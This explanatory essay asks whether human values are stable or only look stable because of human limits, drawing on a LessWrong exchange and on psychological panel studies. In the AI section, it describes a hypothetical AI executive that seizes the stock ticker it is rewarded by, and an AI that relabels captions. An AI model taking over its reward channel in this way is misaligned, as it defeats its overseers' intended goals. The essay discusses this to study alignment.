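# Are human values stable, or do human limits only make them look stable?

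## The claim and the exchange it comes from

A value is something that a person or a society cares about for its own sake. Friendship is a value for most people, but money mostly isn't, since people want it for what it buys. Beliefs about facts aren't values either, though they affect how people act on their values. People tend to treat their values as the fixed part of themselves. Tastes and opinions change, but a woman who cares about her children expects to go on caring about them if she becomes richer or cleverer.

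That constancy can be explained in two ways. On the limits reading, human values stay constant because people's powers, options and self-control are limited, and those values would change if the limits loosened. On the intrinsic reading, something in people holds their values in place and would still do so however much their powers grew. The difference hardly matters while people remain roughly as they are, but it matters a good deal to the question of what would happen to human values if people could rewrite their own minds.

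On 18 July 2022, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that human limits only make human values look stable. He made the argument in a comment of two short paragraphs on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, under an essay mainly about something else. Within a week he had replaced this argument with a different one.

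### People as evidence

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, wrote the essay and credited its main tactic to Quintin Pope. It concerns AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Researchers in the field had a practice problem, which was to work out how to build a machine that maximises the number of diamonds in the world. This is hard even though diamonds look easy to define, because a goal written in terms of atoms has no clear meaning once the machine adopts a better theory of physics that no longer treats atoms as basic. Researchers had responded with proposals about idealised mathematical agents, but Turner thought they had very little evidence to justify that approach.

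He suggested looking at people instead. Some people care about diamonds, so something after their birth must have caused them to, and that process can be studied. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for the idealised agents. He also expected the first general AI systems to acquire values in a way that is more like a human lifetime of learning than like anything in the mathematical proposals. He answered the usual objection, that evolution built the brain haphazardly and human values are a mess, by saying that the evidence for so much essential complexity is surprisingly weak.

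One commenter objected that nobody values diamonds as a form of carbon, and that people want them as scarce symbols of wealth. That is a fair hit on the example, but the argument only needs people to care about some real thing. Another commenter supplied a better case. Suppose one button makes your dog happy while leaving you convinced that it is sad, and a second button does the reverse. Most dog owners would presumably press the first, which suggests that they care about the dog and not just about their impression of it. (The commenter wasn't persuaded: perhaps the owner only values her present estimate of how the dog will feel.)

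### Armstrong's comment, in steps

Armstrong replied that human values are not "particularly stable". Humans are limited, he wrote, and within those limits they identify the stable parts of themselves as their values. With unlimited self-modification and growth in intelligence, the stable parts will be different and "will likely not include much of our current values". He ended with "New entities, new attractors". An attractor is a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Armstrong seems to mean that a person with very different powers would settle into different values.

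The comment contains no numbered argument. This is a reconstruction:

1. Humans are limited, both in intelligence and in their ability to change themselves.
2. Some parts of human character stay constant, and they do so because of those limits.
3. "Human values" is a name for whatever stays constant.
4. So if the limits went, other parts would stay constant.
5. Those parts would include little of what people value now.

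Nobody disputes that humans are limited, so the argument depends mostly on the "because" in step 2, a causal link that Armstrong never quite asserts. He writes of lifting "that stability" where one would expect him to write of lifting the limits, as though the two were the same thing. The argument also needs a stronger claim, that values stay constant *only* because of the limits. If affection, habit or reflection also keeps a value stable, the value may stay the same when the limits are removed.

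Armstrong's argument has another gap, because a somewhat different set of things could stay constant and still overlap heavily with what people value now. To get from "other parts" to "little of what people value now", Armstrong would need a reason to think that the new resting points are far from the old ones, and the comment doesn't give one.

Step 3, the labelling premise, explains why values would *look* stable even if nothing protected them. If we only use the name "values" for things that have lasted, everything we call a value will have lasted. The premise doesn't help to predict what people with greater powers would care about, so someone could reject it and still accept the forecast.

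### Turner's question about pills

Turner answered on 24 July. He wrote that whether he agreed about stability depended on what "particularly stable" meant, and he asked whether any part of his essay relied on that claim. He saw no reason to believe the labelling premise. Then he asked Armstrong to predict what Turner would do if he had pills that could change his values to anything, even to caring about paperclips, and understood what each pill would do. Would Turner really pick one that left him with values almost completely at odds with his present ones?

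The question bears directly on the missing "only", that is, on whether human limits alone make values look stable. Turner's imaginary chooser can change himself, so he is free of one of the limits in Armstrong's comment. But he still has his present values when he chooses, and he will presumably use them.

Armstrong replied the next day that this was the wrong angle, and admitted he had introduced it himself. He offered a new argument, but didn't say which pill he expected Turner to take.

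### The stock ticker

Suppose an AI chief executive is rewarded according to the share price shown on a stock ticker. While the AI is weak, it can raise the number only by making the company more valuable, so it does. Once it is powerful enough, it takes over the ticker and sets the number itself. AI researchers call this wireheading, in which an AI takes over its own reward channel (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022, conference talk) instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

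Armstrong had used the example before, in *Beyond the human training distribution*, where he set aside hacking the ticker as an obvious failure in order to discuss a stranger one. In the July exchange, he used it to argue that the machine's reward function never changed and that the takeover is a perfectly correct extension of it. While the machine was weak, the ticker and the company's value moved together, so nothing in its behaviour could show which of them it was pursuing. Once it was powerful, it could raise the ticker without raising the company's value.

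His general term for this is model splintering, which happens when the concepts someone used to state a goal stop fitting the world. He explained it at length that September on Daniel Filan's podcast, in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (Filan, 2022). Temperature, for example, was once a single everyday idea. It now has at least two successors, a physical quantity that relates energy to entropy and the felt difference between a hot day and a cold one, and the old idea doesn't settle which is the true successor.

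He also gave Filan a toy version of wireheading. An AI learns from pictures of smiling people labeled "happy" and unsmiling people labeled "sad". Face and caption always agree, so the AI doesn't need to tell them apart. Then it gains the ability to alter captions, so it can put "happy" on an unsmiling face. The original examples fit a reward for smiles and a reward for captions equally well. Armstrong was willing to describe the change as a gain in either power or knowledge. The example connects splintering to the limits reading because it shows that a limit can keep two things together for so long that nobody has to say which one they wanted.

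Armstrong's human parallel was contraception, which let people enjoy sex without having children. People now tend to say that their true values survived that change. He thought it closer to the truth that whatever survived has been "retrospectively designated" as the true values, and that what people's values were beforehand is never fully clear.

This is a weaker claim than the one he had made a week earlier. On 18 July he predicted that little of what people now value would remain once the limits were lifted. On 25 July he claimed that the record of the past is ambiguous. That ambiguity doesn't support the prediction, because if nobody can say exactly what the old values were, we can't be confident that they have gone. The two arguments also differ in what changes. In the earlier comment, the constant part of a person gives way to something else, whereas the machine at the ticker keeps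 the same reward function throughout and only its situation changes. All that remains of the prediction is Armstrong's doubt that the purely human way of extending values could reach as far as superintelligence.

### What Turner did not accept

Turner thought the two of them were mostly using words differently, but he rejected the comparison with wireheading outright. In his account, reward strengthens whatever thinking came just before it, but doesn't thereby become what the learner wants. Wireheading is the specific habit of chasing the event that does the strengthening. People who use contraception aren't chasing that event, but acting on some of their several desires, which different experiences have reinforced.

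If Turner is right, the ticker is a poor model of a person, because people don't have a single reward function. Armstrong can call the takeover a correct extension only because the story gives the machine one. Researchers still disagree about how far Turner's account holds for machines. In Steven Byrnes's *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?*, a later dialogue between an imagined optimist and pessimist, the pessimist expects a brain-like AI to end up with a motive something like wireheading.

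Turner and Armstrong agreed that people cope rather well when their picture of the world changes. Turner thought that a mechanism, or "generator", lies behind this, and that researchers should study it rather than just copy the procedure people follow. Armstrong put more weight on the procedure. He argued that the generators come from evolution and from experience of the actual world, so there is little reason to expect them to work far outside it. He compared them to the instinctive human grasp of numbers below five, which evolution may well have supplied but which doesn't extend to larger numbers, whereas the method of addition works for numbers of any size.

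Turner replied that by "generators" he meant the principles the procedure runs on, which one finds by studying how a person learns within a lifetime. He also doubted that small numbers are instinctive. He said the cortex starts out largely random, and he thought it more likely that human brains reliably learn small numbers early than that evolution built them in. The two agreed that human values deserve study, and Turner summed up their remaining disagreement as one about what is instinctive in people and what kind of thing a value is.

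### The intrinsic reading, and Armstrong's middle position

Turner never said that values are stable, so the intrinsic reading also needs some reconstruction. In its strongest form, it holds that people come to care about things in the world, and that this caring enters into all their choices, including choices about what to become. A man who loves his sister, for example, will judge a proposed change to his own mind partly by what it would mean for her. Greater intelligence would let him see sooner that a change would end his love for her, and greater self-control would let him refuse it. On this view, human limits mostly make people fail their values, through ignorance, temptation or weakness, and removing those limits would make people keep to their values more firmly. Changes in their world-model needn't weaken their values either. Parents who learn that children consist of atoms, for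 example, go on loving them.

Another commenter on Turner's essay doubted that caring of this sort would survive great power. The commenter pointed out that people have roughly similar amounts of power, and that they treat animals, which have much less, a good deal worse than they treat each other. Someone who had been all-powerful since birth, and had learned that destroying the opposition ends any conflict, might not care much about anyone. A defender of the essay replied that no bird can lift a ton, yet the principles that keep birds in the air also keep up aircraft that carry far more. Until somebody knows how caring works, the defender argued, nobody can say that it would fail at a larger scale. This is a good reply to confident pessimism, but it applies equally to confident optimism, since the same ignorance prevents anyone from saying that caring would survive.

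Armstrong's considered position lies between the two readings. He wrote on 25 July that he strongly disagreed with Turner if Turner saw humans as beings that keep their values through every change of world-model, but agreed if Turner saw them as beings that "sorta-kinda maintain and adjust" their values. Armstrong calls this maintaining and adjusting value extrapolation, which means extending a value to situations that its original concepts didn't cover. His favourite example, he told Filan, is the path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Votes for women seem to contradict the declaration's wording and intended meaning, yet he sees a fairly straight line from one to the other. He sees legal equality as a similar case. People's instincts about fairness point in many directions and shift with how a story is told, and people built from them a principle that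 nobody had started with.

Some of the tools for this work are preferences about preferences. *Reward splintering for AI design* lists consistency, simplicity, conservatism, respect for the individual and analogy with other values. These don't always give one answer. In the stranger failure in Armstrong's essay on the AI chief executive, the AI has its company make half-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans them and the company closes, but the shareholders own the only ones and gain great prestige from them. Armstrong could imagine judging the case either way. A person's verdict may depend on which analogy comes to mind first, or on how they heard the story. He still thought that such extensions rarely end in disaster, and that people seldom conclude that hacking the ticker is moral. That observation fits poorly with his later comparison of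 contraception with wireheading.

The middle position does not settle whether the original forecast is right. Armstrong told Filan that there is no "true essence of human value" to reach, and he concluded that theory guarantees neither success nor failure in carrying human values into new conditions. He thought they could be extended safely to extreme capabilities, which is more hopeful than his comment of 18 July suggests. But he was describing a method that researchers would have to develop, not what people would do if left to themselves. He regarded the difficulty as a question far more for experiment than for theory.

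## What it means to call a value stable

Turner first responded to Armstrong that it depended on what "particularly stable" meant. The meaning also matters for psychologists who follow the same people for years, because they measure several kinds of stability, and a value can have one kind without the others.

Suppose four people rate how much tradition matters to them, from 0 to 10, and again ten years later. The table gives two possible outcomes.

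| | At the start | Ten years later, case A | Ten years later, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Ben | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Carla | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| David | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In case A everyone has lost three points, but Ana still cares about tradition more than Ben does, and Ben more than Carla. Psychologists call keeping the same order rank-order stability. They measure it with a correlation, which is 1 when everyone keeps their place, 0 when the old order doesn't help predict the new one, and −1 when the order reverses. The correlation in case A is 1, although the average has fallen from 7 to 4 and David hardly cares about tradition any more. In case B the average hasn't moved, so mean-level stability is perfect, but the order has reversed.

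Armstrong was predicting what would happen if human limits loosened in general. A change that moved everybody by the same amount, however large, would leave the rank-order correlation at 1, so a high correlation is weak evidence against him.

Researchers also compare each person's values with that person's earlier ones. If Ana ranked kindness first, freedom second and safety third, and still does ten years later, her profile is stable, even if other people's values have changed. The structure of values, meaning which ones go together and which conflict, can also be stable. People who prize obedience may continue to care less than others about excitement, even while individuals' values and the averages change.

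None of these is quite what Armstrong and Turner were arguing about. Armstrong's word "attractor" implies that a stable value recovers after it is disturbed. A woman who has just had a burglary, for example, may care more about security for some months and then settle back. But a value could recover from every small shock and still give way to a large one. Armstrong's forecast concerns a more demanding kind of stability, in which a value holds across very different circumstances, including ones in which people have far greater powers. Reflective stability is more demanding again. A value has it if its holder would keep the value when able to understand and rewrite it. Surveys can't measure this because no respondent is able to rewrite their values.

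### Schwartz's circle

Most of this research uses a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. He proposed ten values, which he treated as broad goals that guide people across many situations. Benevolence is care for the people one is close to, and universalism is concern for all people and for nature. Power is status and control over others, and achievement is success by the standards of one's society. Hedonism is pleasure, stimulation is novelty and excitement, and self-direction is thinking and acting for oneself. The other three are security, conformity and tradition.

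Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Benevolence and universalism form a group called self-transcendence, which lies opposite self-enhancement (power and achievement). Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism falls between openness and self-enhancement. According to the theory, if one value becomes more important to someone, its neighbours should tend to rise too and the values across the circle should tend to fall.

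In one of his questionnaires, people rate 57 items from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In another, they read short portraits of imaginary people, such as a woman who wants others to recognise her successes, and mark how similar each person is to them.

The theory also explains why there should be a fixed list of values. In this theory, values are socially approved goals that help people meet a few basic survival, psychological and social needs (summarised in Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024, *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*). Everyone has the same needs, so everyone has the same values, though in different proportions. A supporter of the limits reading could accept this and add that the needs themselves come from human limits, since beings that nothing could harm would presumably have little reason to value security.

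The questionnaires are an awkward test of Armstrong's claim. They measure priorities, whereas Armstrong predicted that most current values would drop out altogether. A man whose concern for others slips from first place to third still cares about others. Researchers also often subtract each person's average rating from their scores, because some people rate everything highly. The adjusted scores measure how much someone cares about one thing relative to the rest, so they can't show that a person has come to care less about everything. And some of the ten, power especially, are things many people want as a means, so they aren't all values in the strict sense.

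### What happens to adults over the years

People in their twenties keep their rank relative to one another on each value fairly well. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave the portrait questionnaire to 270 young Italians three times, four years apart, between the ages of 20 and 28. The rank-order correlations for the ten values averaged 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second. On average, conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important over the eight years and achievement became less important, while openness to change did not shift. The structure of values also held up, since changes in different values were related to each other much as the circle predicts.

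A correlation of 0.69 can still indicate stability, because people don't reproduce their own answers exactly even over short periods. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite an average correlation of 0.75 after only six weeks. Hardly anyone's deepest commitments can have changed that much in six weeks, so a good part of the shortfall must come from moods, vague questions and careless answers. The Italians' figures over four years are about as high, which suggests little real reshuffling.

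Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, used a much larger sample of 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75, but followed them for only three years. They found value priorities "highly stable", except that women's conservation values were most stable at age 50 and became less so afterwards. They still thought that values might change slowly throughout life, and three years is too short to settle that.

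The Dutch evidence covers a longer period. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. The average rank-order correlation was 0.53 from one survey to the next and 0.44 over the full twelve years. Over the twelve years, self-direction was the most stable value, at 0.48, and power the least, at 0.38. These correlations are much lower than the Italian ones, but the questionnaires differ. Leijen and colleagues constructed nine of Schwartz's values from an older list of items, and two of the nine, including power, were measured by a single item each. The item for power was "social recognition".

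They also compared each person's ordering of the nine values in 2008 with their ordering in 2020. The correlation averaged 0.61, with a median of 0.70. It was highest among Baby-boomers (0.64) and lowest among Millennials (0.48), and a few people had almost reversed their priorities. It is therefore fair to say that most people's values are stable, but not that everyone's are.

The averages changed most among the Millennials, who were about 21 in 2008. They came to value benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security more, and stimulation and power less. There were only 106 of them, so these details are tentative. Hedonism differed clearly between generations but didn't change within any of them over the twelve years. People born earlier probably never ranked pleasure as high, though a single survey would have made it look as if people lose interest in it as they age.

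Researchers dispute how far this generalises, even within the Netherlands. The sample included only the 24% of the original panel who answered all seven surveys, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu worried that these people's values might differ from those of the rest of the panel. They reanalysed the same panel, using everyone aged 25 to 70 who had completed the value scales (10,860 people). They left out 2020 because of the pandemic and modelled age and birth year differently. They found few differences between generations and a good deal of change within people, continuing into late adulthood. The two analyses therefore reach different conclusions about whether differences between old and young come mainly from when people were born, but both show that younger adults change more.

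German data support the same conclusion. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) studied 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers across 18 years and 19,566 members of the general population across 26 years. All four groups of values changed up to about age 40. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important, and self-enhancement became less important. But the general survey measured conservation with questions about a happy partnership and having children, so a rise in it may only mean that people in their thirties cared more about their families than they had at 21, which few would call a fundamental change in values.

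Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer (2019), in *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, reviewed 19 publications covering 25 adult samples and found moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing transitions. Changes were small and seldom went in the direction that theory or comparisons between age groups had predicted. The review also found preliminary experimental evidence that deliberate interventions can change people's values. This evidence fits better with the idea that ordinary life puts little pressure on values than with the idea that nothing can change them.

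### Wars, degrees and the passage of time

*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) tried to measure how much people's values change after such events. It pooled 35 studies that measured values before and after events such as a war, a university course, emigration or the birth of a child. It expressed each change as Hedges' g, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another. A g of 0.3 means that the average moved by about a third of a standard deviation.

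| Group of values | All events | Education | Emigration | Passage of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.321 | 0.312 | – | 0.372 |
| Conservation | 0.399 | 0.322 | 0.222 | 0.456 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.334 | 0.285 | 0.203 | 0.284 |
| Openness to change | 0.298 | 0.225 | 0.205 | 0.362 |

The last column of the table shows that values changed about as much when researchers only let time pass as they did with education, and generally more than with emigration. The changes that followed a degree or a move abroad might have happened anyway, so these results don't show that either one caused them.

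The estimates are larger for war and terrorism, after which conservation values moved by 0.936, and for regional economic upheavals, at 0.790, but they come from only three and two samples. The table for war also gives a standard error of 5.847, which Pop and David attribute to small and mixed samples. It is more likely a misprint, since the same number appears in that row as the Z value and the confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.16.

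I'd read the overall figures more cautiously. The studies differed so much that Pop and David thought it unsafe to rely on a single global effect (their measure of heterogeneity, I², was 97.7 out of 100). They also looked for change of any kind, without predicting its direction. All four groups in the table have positive numbers, although Schwartz's theory predicts that opposite groups move in opposite directions, so the figures probably measure only the size of the change. If they do leave out direction, random ups and downs can't cancel out, and some of the apparent change is noise. I'd treat a third of a standard deviation as closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate for ordinary events.

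### Updating or returning

Before-and-after comparisons can't show whether a change lasts. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a test for that, using surveys that put the same questions to the same Americans three times over four years. They set two models against each other. In the active updating model, a person's answer is the previous answer plus whatever has influenced her since:

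y(t) = y(t−1) + v(t)

In the settled dispositions model, each answer is a fixed personal baseline, U, plus some temporary influence:

y(t) = U + v(t)

The two models make different predictions about the third answer. Take someone who answers 2 on a five-point scale and then, two years later, 4. If she has updated, the best guess for her next answer is 4. If she has a settled baseline, the two answers are equally good evidence of it, and the best guess is their average, 3. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two possibilities in one equation:

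predicted third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

When φ is 0.5, both earlier answers count equally, as we would expect if people return to a baseline. As φ rises towards 1, the second answer matters more, which suggests lasting change. The other number, β, measures how consistent people's answers are overall.

They applied this to 183 questions and scales about attitudes and habits from the General Social Survey, using data from 2006 to 2014. About 40% showed no sign of updating, and most of the others showed only weak signs. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and in public behaviour such as going to church.

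A year later, Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the test with a method that fits all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They treated each question in each of three panels as a separate case, for a total of 536 cases. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of cases and updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Updating fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, which should find lasting change there because a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it.

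The Dutch figures fit this picture. If every change in people's values had lasted and the next had built on it, correlations of about 0.53 across six successive intervals would have multiplied down to about 0.02 over twelve years. The actual figure was 0.44. Most of the movement between surveys therefore can't have accumulated. (Values that drift slowly, measured with a noisy questionnaire, would produce similar numbers, so this doesn't prove that people return to a fixed point.)

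This is the nearest thing in the survey evidence to Armstrong's attractors, but it has limits. Random error looks exactly like temporary change, so answers to a badly worded question can look like a settled disposition. The α term in the 2020 equation absorbs any shift that moves everyone equally, which the rank-order correlation also fails to detect. Many of the questions concern policies and habits, not values. Vaisey and Kiley also warned that "settled" doesn't mean incapable of lasting change. People might update if their circumstances changed enough, but such changes seem to be rare and mostly major public events.

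Four years is also a short period. *Change in personal culture over the life course (2023)* contrasts these conclusions with growing evidence from long-running panels that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions.

Even if adults never changed their values, a society's values could still change, because people die and others with different views replace them. Kiley and Vaisey point out that in 1972 over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question.

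### The sense of having finished changing

People are poor judges of how stable they are. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued in *The End of History Illusion* (2013) that people of all ages think they have changed a lot but will change little in the future. Their six studies involved more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68.

In the study of values, participants rated how important ten basic values were to them at the time. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the predictions of people at one age with the memories of people a decade older. If 30-year-olds forecast accurately, the change they expect by 40 should roughly match the change that 40-year-olds remember since 30. The expected change was consistently smaller than the remembered change. The gap narrowed with age but didn't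 close.

Critics pointed out that the researchers didn't follow anyone for ten years, and that people may misremember what they used to value. Someone who likes to think she has grown will exaggerate how much her values have changed. The researchers anticipated some of this by also asking about things that are easier to remember, such as a favourite food or a best friend, and found the same gap.

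A mathematical objection is harder to answer. Suppose a man thinks that in ten years tradition will matter to him either two points more or two points less, with equal probability. He is certain that he will change, but his best single guess at his future rating is his present one, so the researchers will record that he expects no change. The questions about favourites are partly open to the same objection, since a person who sees a 40% chance of having a new best friend will reasonably answer that she expects to keep the old one.

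Although the study doesn't firmly establish an illusion, it gives a reason to discount the conviction, common among people who think about their values, that their present values are final. That conviction would feel the same whether or not the values were about to change.

### From one society to another

Comparing societies tests values against a wider range of circumstances than one life usually contains. Researchers have found support for the circular structure in Schwartz's theory in more than 80 countries, using several methods, including asking people to sort values into piles by similarity. A farmer and a banker on different continents may disagree about how much power or kindness matters, but both will tend to find the two hard to combine.

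Priorities vary much more. Hedonism usually ranks near the bottom across cultures, but Leijen and colleagues found it among the more important values for their Dutch sample, and among the top three for Millennials. People who emigrate also tend to change some of their priorities, though the order stays fairly similar.

Schwartz considered spirituality as an eleventh value but left it out because it didn't play a major role in every culture. The list's constancy across cultures is therefore partly a result of how he chose the values, which is a small instance of what the labelling premise describes. Broad categories also help values look stable. According to PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age*, researchers who compared people of different ages found the familiar pattern in the four broad groups, but more complicated and sometimes contradictory patterns in twenty narrower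 values such as curiosity and creativity.

Individuals' values may also tend to shift toward this structure. In 13 samples from seven cultures, with more than 7,000 people, those whose values fitted the usual pattern badly at the start later changed more. We would expect this if conflicting values are uncomfortable to hold together. But the finding is only suggestive, because people who answer carelessly will also seem to have incoherent values, and their answers will also change more between surveys.

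### Stable under ordinary conditions

The evidence for stability is strongest for structure and rank order. Averages drift, especially before 40. There is reasonable evidence that attitudes return to where they were after small disturbances, at least over a few years, but less direct evidence that values do. The basic pattern of conflicts between values holds across differences in wealth, culture and government, but the priorities people give to each value are much less consistent.

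The Dutch pensioners, the young Italians and the German activists all had ordinary human intelligence and lifespans, and none of them could edit their own desires. Both the limits reading and the intrinsic reading predict that such people's values will be fairly stable, so evidence that they are stable doesn't favour either reading.

In these studies, growing up is perhaps the closest thing to a loosening of limits. Between 16 and 40 most people gain money, skill and self-control, and their values change most in those years. The Dutch Millennials came to care more about other people and less about power, which is not what a pessimist about powerful beings would expect. In the Italian sample, though, power became more important over the same stage of life. Young adults also acquire jobs, partners and children along with their new abilities, so it is hard to say which of these changed their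 values.

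## Whether "human values" is a name given afterwards

Every survey of values starts from a list researchers drew up. If the list contains only things that had lasted a long time, people's values will look more durable than they are. This worry underlies the labelling premise, Armstrong's claim that people identify the stable parts of themselves as their values.

The claim that "human values" is a name given afterwards could mean any of three things. People may not notice the values that disappeared, as someone who admires the workmanship of medieval churches forgets the ones that fell down (selection). They may describe values so abstractly that hardly anything could end them, so that "fairness" survives even if every rule about what is fair changes (abstraction). Or they may decide after a change which of the old values were the true ones, as Armstrong thought they had done with contraception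 (hindsight). Any of these could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

### What happened to honour

In the eighteenth century, a British, French or American gentleman might risk his life rather than lose his honour by letting another man call him a liar in public. Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, died in 1804 after a duel with Aaron Burr, although he had written beforehand that he opposed duelling on moral and religious grounds. Honour still matters a great deal in many parts of the world and in most armies. But few Americans would now mention it if asked what human beings fundamentally care about, and it isn't one of Schwartz's ten values.

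Selecting which values to track can make human values look stable. A psychologist who listed the values of army officers in 1780 would have put honour near the top, and anyone who followed that list for two centuries would have recorded a large decline in honour. A psychologist who starts today leaves honour out, traces the remaining values back to 1780, and finds continuity. Neither has made a measurement error. Researchers can avoid this problem by settling the list before looking for change. The Dutch researchers did this in 2008, so selection can't explain the stability they found over the next twelve years, but it could still explain much of the impression that human values have stayed the same for centuries.

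Someone who describes honour abstractly enough can deny that it has gone at all. People still sue for libel and resign to clear their names. Hamilton's motive can be accurately described either as a wish for the respect of his peers or as a readiness to risk death over an insult. The wish is as common as ever, and the Dutch questionnaire has an item for "social recognition", but the readiness has nearly vanished from his country.

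A modern reader will probably think that Hamilton's objections to duelling expressed his real values, and that honour was a pressure society put on him. His own statement gives this some support, since he feared that refusing would end his usefulness in public life, which makes the duel look like a way to preserve it. But an officer of his day could have taken the opposite view, that a man shows what he really cares about by turning up to fight.

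### How general a value may be

Almost any two sets of customs can be described by a phrase broad enough to cover both. Suppose one village divides land equally among all the children, and another leaves everything to the eldest son because he will support his parents. Both villages think their arrangement is fair. If the second village adopts the first one's rule, we can still say that it values fairness, but we could say the same after nearly any other change. The claim that people value fairness does rule out a society in which nobody objects to any division of anything, but people usually mean much more than that when they say that human values have stayed the same.

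Describing values as specifically as possible is no better. A woman who used to write to her mother every week and now phones her has not lost a value. If we counted every abandoned custom as a lost value, we would find values changing constantly, which would prove as little as finding that they never change.

One way to choose the level is to ask why people wanted the thing. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives a legal example. American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above his land, to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, landowners might have been able to sue every airline that crossed their fields. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld that choice, which limited the height of ownership. Sotala suggests that this seemed acceptable because it barely weakened the landowners' position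 and made air travel possible.

If landowners had wanted the air above them only to use their land undisturbed, the narrower rule preserved what they cared about. Any who wanted to control the whole column of air for its own sake lost something. Sotala argues that one can't distinguish these cases from a record of preferences alone, because it leaves out the reasons.

Honour raises the same question. If a gentleman would not have fought over an insult that nobody else had heard, he presumably wanted the respect of others, and a society that grants respect in other ways has kept his value. If he would have fought anyway, because he thought that a man who lets an insult pass is worth less, then a value really has faded. There were probably gentlemen of both kinds. The right level of description therefore depends on facts about motives that may be hard to recover, and is not simply a matter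 of taste.

### Who someone really is

Psychologists have come closest to testing hindsight in their work on the "true self", the part of a person that others take to be who they really are. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they consider good than in behaviour they consider bad. In the first of their three studies, 130 people read short stories about someone who had changed. In one story, some participants read that a man who used to mistreat ethnic minorities now treats them with respect, and others read about the reverse change. Participants then chose whether the new behaviour came from his true self, from a "surface self" learned from society, or neither.

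Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated this with 803 Americans. Each read about four improvements, four declines and four neutral changes, such as switching to a different kind of computer. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the improvements, 2.14 of the declines and 1.46 of the neutral changes to the true self. This is only a tendency, since people also attributed more than half of the declines to the true self. The pattern reversed in a story about a boss. When the boss changed for the better, 180 of 408 people attributed the change to the boss's true self, but when the boss changed for the worse, 233 of 395 did.

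Their second experiment, which also repeated one by Newman and colleagues, bears more directly on hindsight because it compares participants who hold different values. Some stories described a change that liberals would welcome, such as from denying global warming to protecting the environment, and others described one that conservatives would welcome, such as from atheism to religion. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how much each change was due to a true self emerging.

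| Who was judging | Changes liberals would welcome | Changes conservatives would welcome |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Both groups read the same stories but disagreed about who the person had been all along. The original study, with 201 people, found the same pattern, but the effect was much weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size was 0.04 in the original and 0.35 in the replication.

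These judgements may track something real. *Is there really no such thing as the true self?*, a commentary for the International Cognition & Culture Institute, asks why people think that a violent drunk who becomes a model citizen must already have had the goodness in him. One possible answer is that giving up drink takes effort, so the man must have had some motive for it, whereas he could slide into drinking without wanting to. That may partly explain why people see improvements, more than declines, as revealing the true self. It doesn't explain the political result, because a change takes the same effort whoever reads about it.

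People's judgements about someone's true self are connected to their judgements about that person's values, though the two aren't quite the same thing. In five experiments, reported in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) found that the belief that the true self is good affects what people think someone values and whether they think that person is happy or weak-willed.

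This way of judging doesn't seem to be limited to Americans. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues (2018) gave the stories to people in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. After they excluded those who failed an attention check, including 68 of the 170 Singaporeans, 551 people remained. In all four countries, people credited the true self with improvements more often than with declines, and the size of the gap didn't differ significantly between countries. But Americans credited it with an average of 2.51 of the four improvements, and Colombians with 1.68. The participants outside America all came from public universities, so the result may not hold for people with little schooling or in small-scale societies.

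People judge nations in a similar way. De Freitas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants read about a country with morally good laws in some regions and bad laws in others, and tended to conclude that the good laws reflected the country's true essence. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the judgements people make about whole societies. Someone who thinks this way about the past will see duelling as an aberration and equality before the law as what the country stood for all along.

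### Moral traits and lasting traits

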